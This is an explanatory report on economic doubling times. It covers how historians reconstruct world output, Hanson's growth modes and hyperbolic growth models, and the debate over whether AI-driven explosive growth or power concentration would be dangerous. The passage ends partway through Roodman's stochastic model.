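# Economic doubling times and the question of when rapid growth becomes dangerous

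## What is an economic doubling time, and why does anyone fear a short one?

The doubling time of an economy is the time its output would take to double if it kept growing at its current rate. At 3% growth a year that is about 23 years, and at 30% it is under three years. A doubling time carries the same information as an annual growth rate, but it is more convenient for describing long stretches of history. Growth rates of 0.1% and 3% a year both sound small, but an economy takes about 700 years to double at the first rate and about 23 at the second.

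World output now doubles roughly every two decades. Through most of history, doubling took many centuries. Some researchers expect the doubling time to fall again, to years or even months, most likely because of artificial intelligence (AI), while others expect no such drop. Those who take the possibility seriously disagree about what would make such fast growth dangerous. Some think speed itself is the hazard, and others think speed matters little unless one group grows much faster than everyone else.

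### The formula

Write g for the annual growth rate, so that 3% growth means g = 0.03. Each year multiplies output by 1 + g, and T years multiply it by (1 + g)^T. The doubling time is the value of T at which that factor reaches 2:

(1 + g)^T = 2

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives T ln(1 + g) = ln 2, and so

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Output after 25 years, starting from 1 |
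| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 |
| 3% | 23 years | 2.1 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 3.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 700 |
| 100% | 1 year | about 34 million |

The popular shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate relies on ln(1 + g) being nearly equal to g when g is small. It works well at 3%, but at 100% it gives a doubling time of 0.7 years instead of one.

Several of these rows match figures used in the debate. Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* takes 2% as a decent guess for growth in the richest economies. Liron Shapira's *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes the economist Robin Hanson's figure of 15 years for the world economy's current doubling time. The usual threshold for "explosive growth" is 30% a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* traces that definition to the researchers Tom Davidson, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu,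 who wanted a rate about ten times the historical norm.

The formula projects one year's growth over decades, but a single year's growth is noisy. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026). Those rates give doubling times of 20, 23 and 21 years. The difference comes from a war that pushed up energy prices, not from a deep change in the world economy. A doubling time is more informative when it is calculated from average growth over many years.

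The formula works for any period, not just a calendar year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a toy example in which automated factories can, in two years, build as many new factories as already exist. If three quarters of them are used for this and the rest make other goods, the stock grows by a factor of 1.75 every two years. Its doubling time is then 2 × ln 2 / ln 1.75, or about two and a half years. This is the simplest picture of how an economy could come to double so quickly. The things that produce output start producing more of themselves, so growth no longer depends on more people growing up and taking jobs.

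Even ordinary growth rates produce strange results if they last. The historian Ian Morris, quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, notes that another century at 3.5% would make the economy about 30 times larger, and he doubts that the resources now in use could support such an economy. Karnofsky calculates that after 8,200 years of 2% annual growth, output would be about 3 × 10^70 times today's level, which is more than one present-day world economy for every atom in the galaxy. If output doubled every year, it would reach the same ceiling within about 250 years. A very short doubling time could therefore only be temporary, but a lot could still go wrong in those 250 years.

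### What exactly doubles

The quantity in question is usually gross world product (GWP), the value of all the goods and services that the world produces in a year, after an adjustment for inflation. The adjustment matters a good deal. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) gives the IMF's forecast of world inflation in 2026 as 4.7%, alongside real growth of 3.1%. Taken together, those figures mean that the money value of output rises by about 7.9%, since 1.031 × 1.047 ≈ 1.079. At that pace the money value doubles in nine years, while the actual quantity of goods and services needs 23. (The sum is rough, because inflation forecasts track consumer prices and GWP includes much that consumers never buy.)

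Adding up the output of different countries also requires a common set of prices. Purchasing power parity (PPP) values the same goods at the same price in every country, so a haircut in Dhaka counts for as much as an identical haircut in Zurich. At market exchange rates, the Dhaka haircut would count for far less. Poorer countries therefore make up a larger share of world output measured at PPP, and when they grow faster than rich countries, the PPP total grows faster than the total at market exchange rates. Poorer countries are growing faster now. The Korea Times reports that the IMF forecasts 2026 growth of 3.7% in developing and emerging economies and 2.1% in advanced economies.

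Total output and output per person also have different doubling times. On the World Bank's PPP figures, in constant prices, GWP rose from about 79 trillion dollars in 2000 to about 180 trillion in 2025, which is 3.4% a year, a doubling time of 21 years. Output per person grew by only 2.2% a year, which doubles it in 32 years, and the rest of the increase came from population growth. Output per person is the better measure of living standards, but the debate about catastrophe mostly uses total output, because that is what pays for laboratories, factories and armies.

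### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. The absolute increase gets bigger every year, but the doubling time stays the same. An economy that grows by 0.1% a year forever is growing exponentially, so it is a mistake to use "exponential" to mean "very fast", as people often do.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table compares two imaginary economies that both start at size 1 and take 100 years to double for the first time.

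| Size of economy | Exponential: year | Exponential: growth rate | Hyperbolic: year | Hyperbolic: growth rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.7% | 100 | 1% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.7% | 150 | 2% |
| 8 | 300 | 0.7% | 175 | 4% |
| 16 | 400 | 0.7% | 187.5 | 8% |
| 32 | 500 | 0.7% | 193.75 | 16% |

For the first century the two economies are hard to tell apart. Then the hyperbolic economy's doublings take 50 years, 25, 12.5 and so on. The sum 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … approaches 200, so output in the equation becomes infinite in year 200. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. No real economy can do this, and Karnofsky suggests reading such a result as a prediction of the fastest growth possible before physical limits take over.

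The growth rate in this example is proportional to the size of the economy, but it could instead be proportional to size raised to some power B. Each doubling then takes 2^(−B) times as long as the last. With B = 1, the doubling time halves at every step, as in the table. With B = 0.5, it shrinks by about 29% at every step, and the singularity comes in year 341 instead of year 200. Any B above zero eventually produces a singularity, while B = 0 gives plain exponential growth. It therefore matters a good deal whether B has been positive in the past and whether it still is.

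The doubling-time formula assumes a constant growth rate. Applied to the hyperbolic economy in year 0, it gives about 139 years, but the economy actually doubles in 100. When the growth rate is rising, the formula always overestimates how long the next doubling will take.

### How short the doubling time might get

Nothing in the current figures looks explosive. The case for expecting a short doubling time rests on what AI might do later, and forecasts of that differ widely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add no more than 0.9% to US output over ten years. The US economy now grows by 2.3% a year, so a gain of that size would bring the end of a thirty-year doubling forward by about five months. The same paper reports that Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds of explosive growth by the end of this century, with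 a lot of uncertainty. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a report for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Karnofsky co-founded, Davidson judges explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made a forecast that is among the fastest. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns it into a scenario in which world growth runs at about 2% until the end of 2026, jumps to 15% in 2027 and stays at 30% from 2028. The doubling time would fall from 34 years to five and then to under three within two years.

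People in this debate are used to such numbers, and their vocabulary can mislead outsiders. They use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming effects on the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a "slow" takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, around six times the present rate.

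### The two fears

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Even a terrible depression or world war does not count if people recover from it. Power concentration is a shift of economic, military or political control to a much smaller group. It comes in degrees, and extreme cases can also be existential catastrophes. For example, a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow could destroy most of humanity's potential even if people stayed alive.

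The first position holds that rapid change is dangerous because the work of making it safe can't keep up. Suppose a country needs seven years to notice a new hazard, argue about it and pass a law. At 3% growth, the economy is 23% larger by the time the law takes effect. At 30% growth it is six times larger, and if output doubles every year it is 128 times larger and the law is probably out of date. Karnofsky expects that in a growth explosion everything would change "far faster than humans can process it". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also applied the worry to ordinary growth, arguing in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (2013) that a slower economy would leave more time for research on safe AI.

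The second position is about differences between growth rates. If everyone's output doubled every year, everyone's share of world output would stay the same. But suppose a group with 1% of world output grows at 30% a year while the rest grows at 3%. World growth in the first year is still only about 3.3%, which nobody would find alarming, yet after about twenty years the group produces as much as everyone else combined. The Oxford economist Carvalho warns that without countermeasures, inequality may exceed anything seen so far even if there is no AI-driven take-off. His closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. Hanson expects the world economy to double every few months at some point in the next few centuries, and thinks people would do fine so long as each AI venture remained a small part of the economy.

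### Why the answer matters for slowing down

Slower growth would give legislators and safety researchers more years per doubling, but it may not make disaster less likely. *The basic argument*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that growth brings forward the solutions to man-made risks along with the risks themselves, so faster growth may change the date of the danger without changing the odds. The same reasoning would apply to slowing down. Anyone who favors slower growth as a safety measure therefore needs to show that some protective work doesn't speed up along with the economy. Elections and treaty negotiations are plausible candidates. Katja Grace's *Economic growth and parallelization of work* summarizes Yudkowsky's argument that safety research is another, because its insights build on one another and extra researchers working side by side help less.

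If the hazard is that one group outgrows the rest, slowing everybody down helps much less. If both growth rates in the example above were halved, the small group would still draw level with the rest of the world, but in about forty years instead of twenty. Who slows down matters more, because a pause by the leader narrows the gap and a pause by its more cautious rivals widens it. Some remedies involve no slowing, such as the competition policy Carvalho favours or faster growth among those who are behind.

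Slowing the economy also doesn't necessarily slow technology. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post gives the example of a cold war between the United States and China, which would hold back growth while speeding up research with military uses. On the first position, that could mean less wealth and no extra time. On the second, the main question would be whether either side was pulling ahead.

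## How has the doubling time of the world economy been measured?

Nobody measured world output in 1700, so any long series of gross world product (GWP) is a modern reconstruction. For recent decades, researchers use national accounts, the official statistics of what each country produces. For earlier centuries, they rely mostly on Angus Maddison, a British economic historian who spent much of his career estimating the incomes of past societies. For antiquity and prehistory, they infer output from little more than rough population estimates. A doubling time for the years since 1990 is therefore far more reliable than one for the first millennium.

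### Recent decades

One widely used series, Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run*, covers the years 1 to 2025. Its figures from 1990 on come from the World Bank. Each country's statisticians add up the value that resident producers create, in local currency, and adjust the total for inflation. The World Bank then converts the results into international dollars using purchasing power parity (PPP). One international dollar at 2021 prices buys what one US dollar bought in the United States in 2021.

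The conversion rates come from the International Comparison Program, which collects the prices of thousands of goods and services in each country. It does this in rounds several years apart, as Our World in Data explains.

World Bank figures of this kind begin in 1990. For earlier years, Our World in Data works backwards from the 1990 level using growth rates from the Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's research. If the World Bank puts the economy at 100 in 1990 and the Maddison Project finds 25% growth over the previous decade, the joined series puts it at 80 in 1980. For years before 1820, Our World in Data uses growth rates from the last database Maddison himself released.

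Joining series this way keeps the growth rates but discards the original levels. This doesn't affect doubling times, which depend only on the ratio of output at two dates. According to the advocacy site Human Progress, GWP rose from $430 billion in 1500 to $1.2 trillion in 1820, in 2011 prices. Maddison's own figures, in 1990 prices, are $248 billion and $694 billion. Output grew 2.8-fold in both series.

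### Maddison's reconstructions

Maddison estimated GWP for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820, 1870 and 1913, and for more recent dates. The basic method is to estimate each region's population and income per head, multiply them, and add up the results. Many countries have decent production statistics for the late nineteenth century. The evidence from before 1820 is much thinner, so estimates for that period rely more on assumptions.

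In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (Equitable Growth, 2014), the economist Bradford DeLong describes one set of assumptions that Maddison favoured in the 1990s. The assumptions are that, between 1500 and 1820, income per head stayed constant in Asia and Africa, grew by 0.1% a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and by 0.2% a year in Western Europe. At 0.2% a year, income per head nearly doubles over the 320 years. If these assumptions are right, most of the growth in world output before 1820 came from population growth.

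Historians have since replaced some of the assumptions with evidence. Bolt and Zanden (2014) recount in *The Maddison Project* that colleagues of Maddison founded the project in March 2010 to pool research on historical national accounts. Its latest release, the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2023), covers 169 countries up to 2022. The centre's announcement, *The Maddison Project* (2024), highlights income estimates for 13 countries that go back centuries before the Industrial Revolution. It concludes that some places grew before 1820 but that the world economy started to accelerate only afterwards.

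Estimates go back much further for some countries than for others. Among the studies that Our World in Data lists as sources for the database, those for Japan start in 724, England in 1252, France in 1276, Nigeria in 1885 and Kenya in 1904. The best early work uses surviving accounts. For France, historians used wages and prices from sources such as records of work on Chartres Cathedral (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*).

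However, data from a few well-documented countries can't provide a world total, so both Our World in Data and David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, still use Maddison's old figures for world growth before 1820.

### Inferring output from population

DeLong's 1998 series was the first to cover a million years of world output. Roodman later built another of that length, using Maddison's figures for income per person where they exist. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, counts only DeLong's series and the Maddison Project as close to best practice for long-run world growth. DeLong had no output data for almost all of those million years and jokes that he had to make data up out of thin air, though he had a reason to expect the invented numbers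 to be roughly right.

With plenty of food and land, a preindustrial population can double every generation, as European settlers in the Americas did. Yet from 5000 BC to 1345 world population grew by only 0.07% a year. DeLong infers that most people lived barely above subsistence, because if they had been much richer, more of their children would have survived. Skeletons support this inference, since adult men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 today.

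To turn this argument into numbers, DeLong compared population growth with Maddison's estimates of income per head from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War. The two rose together. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income per head, in 1990 dollars. He assumed that the same line held in earlier periods:

income per head = a + 1,165 × p

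Here p is population growth in percent per year, and a is the income at which population stays constant. When p is 0.07, income is only about $82 above that level. DeLong multiplied these incomes by the economist Michael Kremer's population figures to get GWP.

Roodman objects that the line comes from a period when the world was escaping subsistence, so it may not hold for the millennia when nearly everyone lived at subsistence. He also objects that it poorly matched the estimates Maddison later published for earlier dates. Maddison estimates that income per head fell from $467 in year 1 to $453 in year 1000, while DeLong's method shows it rising from $404 to $494. Maddison could be the one who is wrong. But DeLong also uses population both to count people and to estimate their incomes, so any error in the population series affects both.

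The income estimates differ by only about $60 a head in year 1 and $40 in year 1000, but the difference has a large effect on the doubling time. The table multiplies each set of incomes by the matching population estimates.

| Population | Income per head | GWP in year 1 (1990 dollars) | GWP in year 1000 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kremer | DeLong's method | $69 billion | $131 billion | about 1,100 years |
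| Kremer | Maddison | $79 billion | $120 billion | about 1,700 years |
| Maddison | Maddison | $105 billion | $121 billion | about 5,000 years |

Output did not double during the millennium in any of these versions. The "doubling time" is how long doubling would take at the average growth rate, which was so close to zero that small changes in the inputs change the result greatly.

### Doubling times since 1500

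The figures become more useful from 1500. In the next table, GWP up to 2000 comes from Maddison's final database of 2010. His figures stop in 2008, so the 2025 entry is his figure for 2000 multiplied by about 2.28, the factor by which the World Bank's PPP series grew over those 25 years.

| Year | GWP (billions of 1990 international dollars) | Annual growth since previous date | Doubling time at that rate |
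| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1500 | 248 | | |
| 1700 | 371 | 0.2% | 344 years |
| 1820 | 694 | 0.5% | 133 years |
| 1870 | 1,110 | 0.9% | 74 years |
| 1913 | 2,733 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1950 | 5,330 | 1.8% | 38 years |
| 1973 | 16,020 | 4.9% | 14.5 years |
| 2000 | 36,700 | 3.1% | 23 years |
| 2025 | 83,600 | 3.4% | 21 years |

The calculation for 1950 to 1973 goes as follows. Output grew by a factor of

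16,020 / 5,330 = 3.006

over 23 years. The growth rate that produces this increase is

g = 3.006^(1/23) − 1 = 0.049

or 4.9% a year, and so

T = ln 2 / ln 1.049 = 0.693 / 0.0478 = 14.5 years

Choosing a different population series changes some of the entries. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) uses Maddison's incomes per head but takes its population figures from elsewhere, and its GWP figure for 1820 is $741 billion, about 7% above Maddison's.

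### The peak and the slowdown

The world economy grew faster between 1950 and 1973 than in any other period of comparable length. Since then the doubling time has risen from under 15 years to over 20. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses DeLong's series, likewise finds that growth has slowed over the last half-century after a long acceleration. Roodman fitted a statistical model of accelerating growth to the historical record and found that growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts.

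Slower population growth accounts for about half of the change. World population grew by about 1.9% a year between 1950 and 1973, and has grown by 1.1% a year since 2000. Output per head grew by 2.9% a year in the earlier period and 2.2% in the later one. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968, according to Roodman, and has since halved.

The apparent size of the slowdown depends on the starting year. Some of the postwar boom was recovery from two world wars and a depression. Combining the wars, the depression and the boom into one period, from 1913 to 1973, gives a doubling time of 23.5 years, compared with about 22 years from 1973 to 2025. That comparison shows no slowdown, but little acceleration either. Between 1820 and 1913, by contrast, the doubling time fell by more than half from one interval in the table to the next.

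### Growth in 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, the IMF put global economic growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026. Both figures are below the pre-pandemic average of 3.7%, which *Global economic growth to reach 3.2% in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026* (TASS, 2025) reported the IMF citing a year earlier.

Estimates of world growth are revised even for recent years. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) projected growth of 3.2% for 2025. The estimate had risen to 3.4% by April 2026, according to Xinhua's *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026), and was 3.5% in October 2026. These revisions shortened the doubling time implied by that one year's growth from 22 years to 20, even though most of 2025 was already over when the IMF made the first of these estimates.

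Growth also varies widely around the world average. The IMF expects Iraq's economy to shrink by 16% in 2026 because of the war in the Middle East, while investment in AI supports growth elsewhere. Just 32 countries account for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). Petya Koeva Brooks, the IMF's deputy research director, told Reuters that world growth would have fallen to 2.5% if countries had not drawn down oil reserves, found other suppliers and cut their demand for oil. At that rate, the world economy would double in 28 years. Short-run movements like these are weak evidence of whether the world's long-run growth rate is changing.

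### Why published figures differ

Hanson puts the current doubling time of the world economy at 15 years, while the IMF's forecast for 2026 implies 23 years. Roodman notes that gross world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, a doubling time of 19 years. These figures can all be reasonable because they use different periods and different definitions of output.

Roodman's period ends just before the pandemic. Doubling in 19 years requires average growth of 3.7% a year, the same as the IMF's pre-pandemic average. The World Bank's figures for 2000 to 2025 include the pandemic and the slower years after it, so they give a doubling time of 21 years.

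Hanson's older estimate of 15 years comes from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), which divides history into periods and gives each a typical doubling time. The estimate covers the whole industrial period, so it includes the boom after 1950. But the choice of period can't explain the whole gap, because Maddison's figures for 1950 to 2000 give average growth of 3.9% and a doubling time of 18 years. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how DeLong, whose series Hanson used, treats new goods.

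#### New and better goods

Conventional estimates value past output at recent prices. This method can measure growth in the output of bread or cloth, but it accounts poorly for goods that did not exist before. DeLong says he would be extremely unhappy if he could spend his present income only on things that people already made before 1800. Maddison's method would not count that restriction as a loss.

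DeLong adjusted his estimates to reflect the economist William Nordhaus's argument that standard figures greatly understate growth because they don't fully account for new kinds of goods. In some economic models, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of kinds of goods available. DeLong estimated that about three quarters of world spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. That would mean there are roughly four times as many kinds now, so he multiplied growth in output per head since 1800 by an extra factor of four. He calls this step somewhat arbitrary and also publishes a version without it, labelled "ex-Nordhaus".

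A fourfold gain spread evenly over two centuries adds 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. This raises the 3.9% rate for 1950 to 2000 to about 4.7%, which gives a doubling time of 15 years. This matches the figure from Hanson, who used the version of DeLong's series with the adjustment.

The adjustment makes the biggest difference when growth is slow. It shortens the doubling time for 1820 to 1870 from 74 years to about 42, but for 1950 to 1973 only from 14.5 years to 12.7. Roodman leaves it out. He points out that goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800, at least in many places, and that nobody has measured by how much. Adjusting only the last two centuries would exaggerate the difference between modern growth and what came before. Leaving the adjustment out seems right for comparisons across all of history. But some correction of this kind is probably needed to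 judge how much better off people have become since 1800, even if the factor of four is little more than a guess.

#### PPP and market exchange rates

The IMF's headline growth rate weights countries by their output at PPP. At market exchange rates, advanced economies produce nearly 60% of world output. With that share, and the IMF's 2026 forecasts for advanced economies and for the rest of the world, world growth comes to

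0.6 × 2.1% + 0.4 × 3.7% = 2.7%

and the doubling time is 26 years instead of 23. No country's growth has changed in this calculation.

PPP is better for comparing quantities of goods and living standards. Market exchange rates have some merit for measuring what a country can buy abroad. A computer chip costs about the same everywhere, and cheap local services such as haircuts don't make it easier to import one.

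PPP figures also depend on the year of the price comparison. Suppose one country grows by 8% a year and the rest of the world by 1%. If the price comparison gives the first country 10% of world output, world output grows by 1.7% a year and doubles in 41 years. If it gives that country 20%, world output grows by 2.4% a year and doubles in 29 years. The Maddison Project uses 1990 price comparisons for years up to 1990 and 2011 comparisons for years since 2011, and adjusts the years between to connect them, according to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*. *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2025) examines the biases that different choices create in income estimates for the years before 1940.

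The main estimates of the recent doubling time compare as follows.

| Basis | Annual growth | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maddison, 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 14.5 years |
| Maddison, 1950–2000, with new goods | 4.7% | 15 years |
| Maddison, 1950–2000 | 3.9% | 18 years |
| Roodman, 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 19 years |
| World Bank at PPP, 2000–2025 | 3.4% | 21 years |
| IMF at PPP, 2026 | 3.1% | 23 years |
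| IMF growth rates with market weights, 2026 | 2.7% | 26 years |

For this report, "about two decades" is a fair summary of the doubling time. An estimate of 15 years covers a period of faster growth or uses a broader measure of output, so it isn't directly comparable with an estimate of 23 years.

### How large the errors are

The best available error ranges are for population. Roodman takes them from a database that climate modellers use. They are ±1% for 2000, ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for year 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BC. Its compilers do not say how likely the true value is to lie inside each range, so the ranges are only a rough guide. Estimates of income per head add further error.

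The next table shows how such errors change the doubling time if only the starting figure of each interval is wrong. The first row uses Kremer's population estimates and Maddison's income estimates.

| Interval | Error in starting figure | Central doubling time | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–1000 | ±75% | 1,700 years | from 385 years to no growth at all |
| 1700–1820 | ±25% | 133 years | 91 to 207 years |
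| 1913–1950 | ±5% | 38 years | 36 to 41 years |
| 2000–2025 | ±1% | 21 years | 20.8 to 21.3 years |

In the first row, if the world's population in year 1 was 75% larger than Kremer's estimate, the world had more people in year 1 than in year 1000, and the economy shrank over the millennium.

Published estimates of past world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement gives little reassurance because historians have borrowed heavily from one another. Maddison relied on a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for much of the period before 1500. DeLong warns that similar estimates may still be wrong, and he mentions one source that puts the population around 5000 BC at eight times the usual figure.

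The prehistoric population figures are even less reliable. Hanson considered DeLong's figures for the period before 10,000 BC out of date and replaced one of them with a 1984 estimate of about half a million people. Roodman later checked that estimate and found that its assumptions, 0.28 people per square kilometre over an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres, give 9.65 million people. He wrote to the author, who readily accepted that the paper probably contained a mistake.

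Some conclusions hold despite errors of this size. If one end of an interval is wrong by a factor of two, the count of doublings is off by one. That ruins an estimate for the first millennium, when the economy doubled less than once, but matters much less over longer periods. Roodman puts GWP at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, from 4 million people living on $400 a year each. Getting from there to $79 billion in year 1 takes 5.6 doublings, averaging about 1,800 years each. One doubling more or fewer would change the average to about 1,500 or 2,200 years. Either way, the economy took dozens of times longer to double than it does now.

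The evidence that growth has slowed since 1973 is also strong. If the economy had kept doubling every 14.5 years until 2000, output that year would have been almost 60% higher than Maddison's figure. No plausible mistake in modern national accounts is that big. Unmeasured improvements in goods could in principle make up the difference, but they would have to have added 1.7 percentage points a year more to growth after 1973 than before. DeLong's entire adjustment for new goods adds only 0.7 points.

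The data can't support a detailed account of how growth changed before about 1700. Many of the points in the long series are inferred from other figures rather than observed separately. Roodman has incomes for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and he fills in the dates between by assuming that income per head rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows world income per head falling between 1300 and 1400, when the Black Death killed much of Europe's population, although historians think that the Europeans who survived became richer. A curve drawn through such points partly reproduces the assumptions used to estimate them. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has criticized attempts to infer a smooth acceleration from these early figures, and the size of the errors supports his criticism.

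## Has growth kept speeding up, and could it do so again?

Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, estimates that the world economy grows perhaps a hundred times faster than it did in prehistory. But growth has slowed over the last fifty years. Researchers have drawn two different curves through this history. In one, the growth rate held steady for long periods and jumped twice, once when people took up farming and again when they industrialized. In the other, the growth rate rose more or less continuously as the economy got bigger. If extended into the future, either curve leads to an economy that doubles in years, months or even weeks. Whether it makes sense to extend them depends on what made growth speed up in the past and whether that cause still operates.

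### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson used 54 estimates of world output from 2 million BC to AD 2000, most of them from DeLong. He proposed that they all reflect a handful of "growth modes", each with its own doubling time.

The simplest version of Hanson's model adds exponential curves together. Suppose hunting output doubles every 230,000 years and farming output every 860. If farming starts out tiny, the total grows at hunting's pace for a very long time, then at farming's pace once farming overtakes hunting. Hanson needed four such curves, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. He couldn't find a natural meaning for the 58-year curve, which seems to be needed only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt.

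His preferred version replaces the sum with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) combination, a formula that economists use for things that can partly stand in for one another:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one. With a = 1 this is the plain sum. A larger a makes the switch more sudden, because the total's growth rate is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted in proportion to x^a and y^a. When a is near zero, the weights shift slowly even if y is growing much faster than x, so the switch is gradual.

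| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of output | Value of a on entering the mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

Hanson attributes the sudden first switch to farming and hunting competing for the same land and labor. But industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made goods farmers could use.

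The 6.3-year doubling time in Hanson's model is the pace that industry reaches only when the transition is over, so it is much shorter than the roughly two decades the economy now takes to double. With his numbers, industry's weight in the average rises from 10% in about 1807 to 90% in about 2233, so the world should now be roughly halfway. For the years since he wrote, 2000 to 2025, his formula implies that output should have grown 3.8-fold, with the doubling time falling to about 12 years. On the World Bank's figures, output grew 2.28-fold. Adding DeLong's allowance for new goods, which Hanson's data include, raises that only to about 2.7. The acceleration that this version of the model implies for the early twenty-first century has not happened.

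Both versions fit the older data closely, with average errors of 1.7% for the CES version and 1.8% for the sum. The best hyperbolic curve had an average error of 10% and went to infinity in 2004. But Hanson's versions each have eight adjustable numbers, compared with three for a simple hyperbola, so they should fit better whether or not growth modes are real.

### From two transitions to a third

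Farming doubled output 246 times faster than hunting, and industry doubles it 144 times faster than farming. Hanson takes a third ratio from before there was any economy, when the brain size of the largest-brained animals doubled about every 34 million years, roughly 150 times more slowly than hunting output. If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these three factors, output will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. According to Roodman, a later version of Hanson's paper puts the next doubling time at a matter of days.

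The three estimates are within a week of each other, but they rest on very little evidence. Only two of the ratios compare one economy with another, and Hanson concedes that brain size isn't directly comparable with output. The hunting figure depends on two population estimates for dates before 10,000 BC, and Roodman found an apparent mistake in one of them. The choice of formula matters even more. The sum of exponentials fits the data almost as well, and with it the same reasoning gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years.

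The method would have worked fairly well once before. Someone who knew only the brain, hunting and farming figures could have predicted that the economy would double every four to six years in the mode after farming. That nearly matches the figure of 6.3 years, but that figure is itself an extrapolation. The fastest doubling time the world has sustained for a couple of decades is about 14.5 years, or a little under 13 with the allowance for new goods.

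Hanson's models predict the dates of transitions less well than the speeds of growth. If industry lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the CES version puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996. Basing the estimate on the brain-size era instead gives 2072, and another way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson also fitted his models to data ending in 1900. The sum of exponentials then predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES version predicted only 22-fold because it put the industrial transition forty years too late.

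Hanson admits it is hard to see in detail how an economy could double in two weeks. He suggests that a new growth mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology, and that it can grow unnoticed for a long time inside the old one. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. When he wrote, computer hardware had been doubling every year or two for decades. If a new mode doubled output every 2.3 weeks, the economy would grow by a larger factor in six years than it had since 2 million BC, unless it reached physical limits first.

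### The hyperbolic curve

The rival model has no separate periods. It applies the hyperbolic growth described in the first section to all of history:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the economy, s is a constant, and B is the same exponent as before. When B is above zero, the time left until output becomes infinite is 1 / (B × the current growth rate). With B = 1 and growth of 2% a year, that is 50 years.

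Roodman traces the equation to a 1960 article in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who fitted it to estimates of world population over 2,000 years. Their argument was about how people affect one another. If two separate groups each grow by 2% a year, together they also grow by 2%. But if the groups copy each other's inventions, both may grow faster than they would have alone, so size raises the growth rate. The fitted curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The equation had matched the past estimates, but it began to fail within a decade of publication. As of early October 2026, five weeks before that date, population is growing about half as fast as it was in 1968.

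In 1993, Michael Kremer, whose population figures DeLong used, fitted a similar equation to a million years of population estimates ending in 1960 and found B = 1.22. He used population as a stand-in for output, assuming that incomes stayed near subsistence. His data left out the later worldwide fall in birth rates.

### Roodman's version

Roodman, writing in 2020, added chance to the equation:

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

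The term δ stands for gains or losses that don't depend on the economy's size. The shocks stand for events such as an epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Such a delay also slows everything that would have followed from it, so the model produces a wide range of possible histories instead of one curve.

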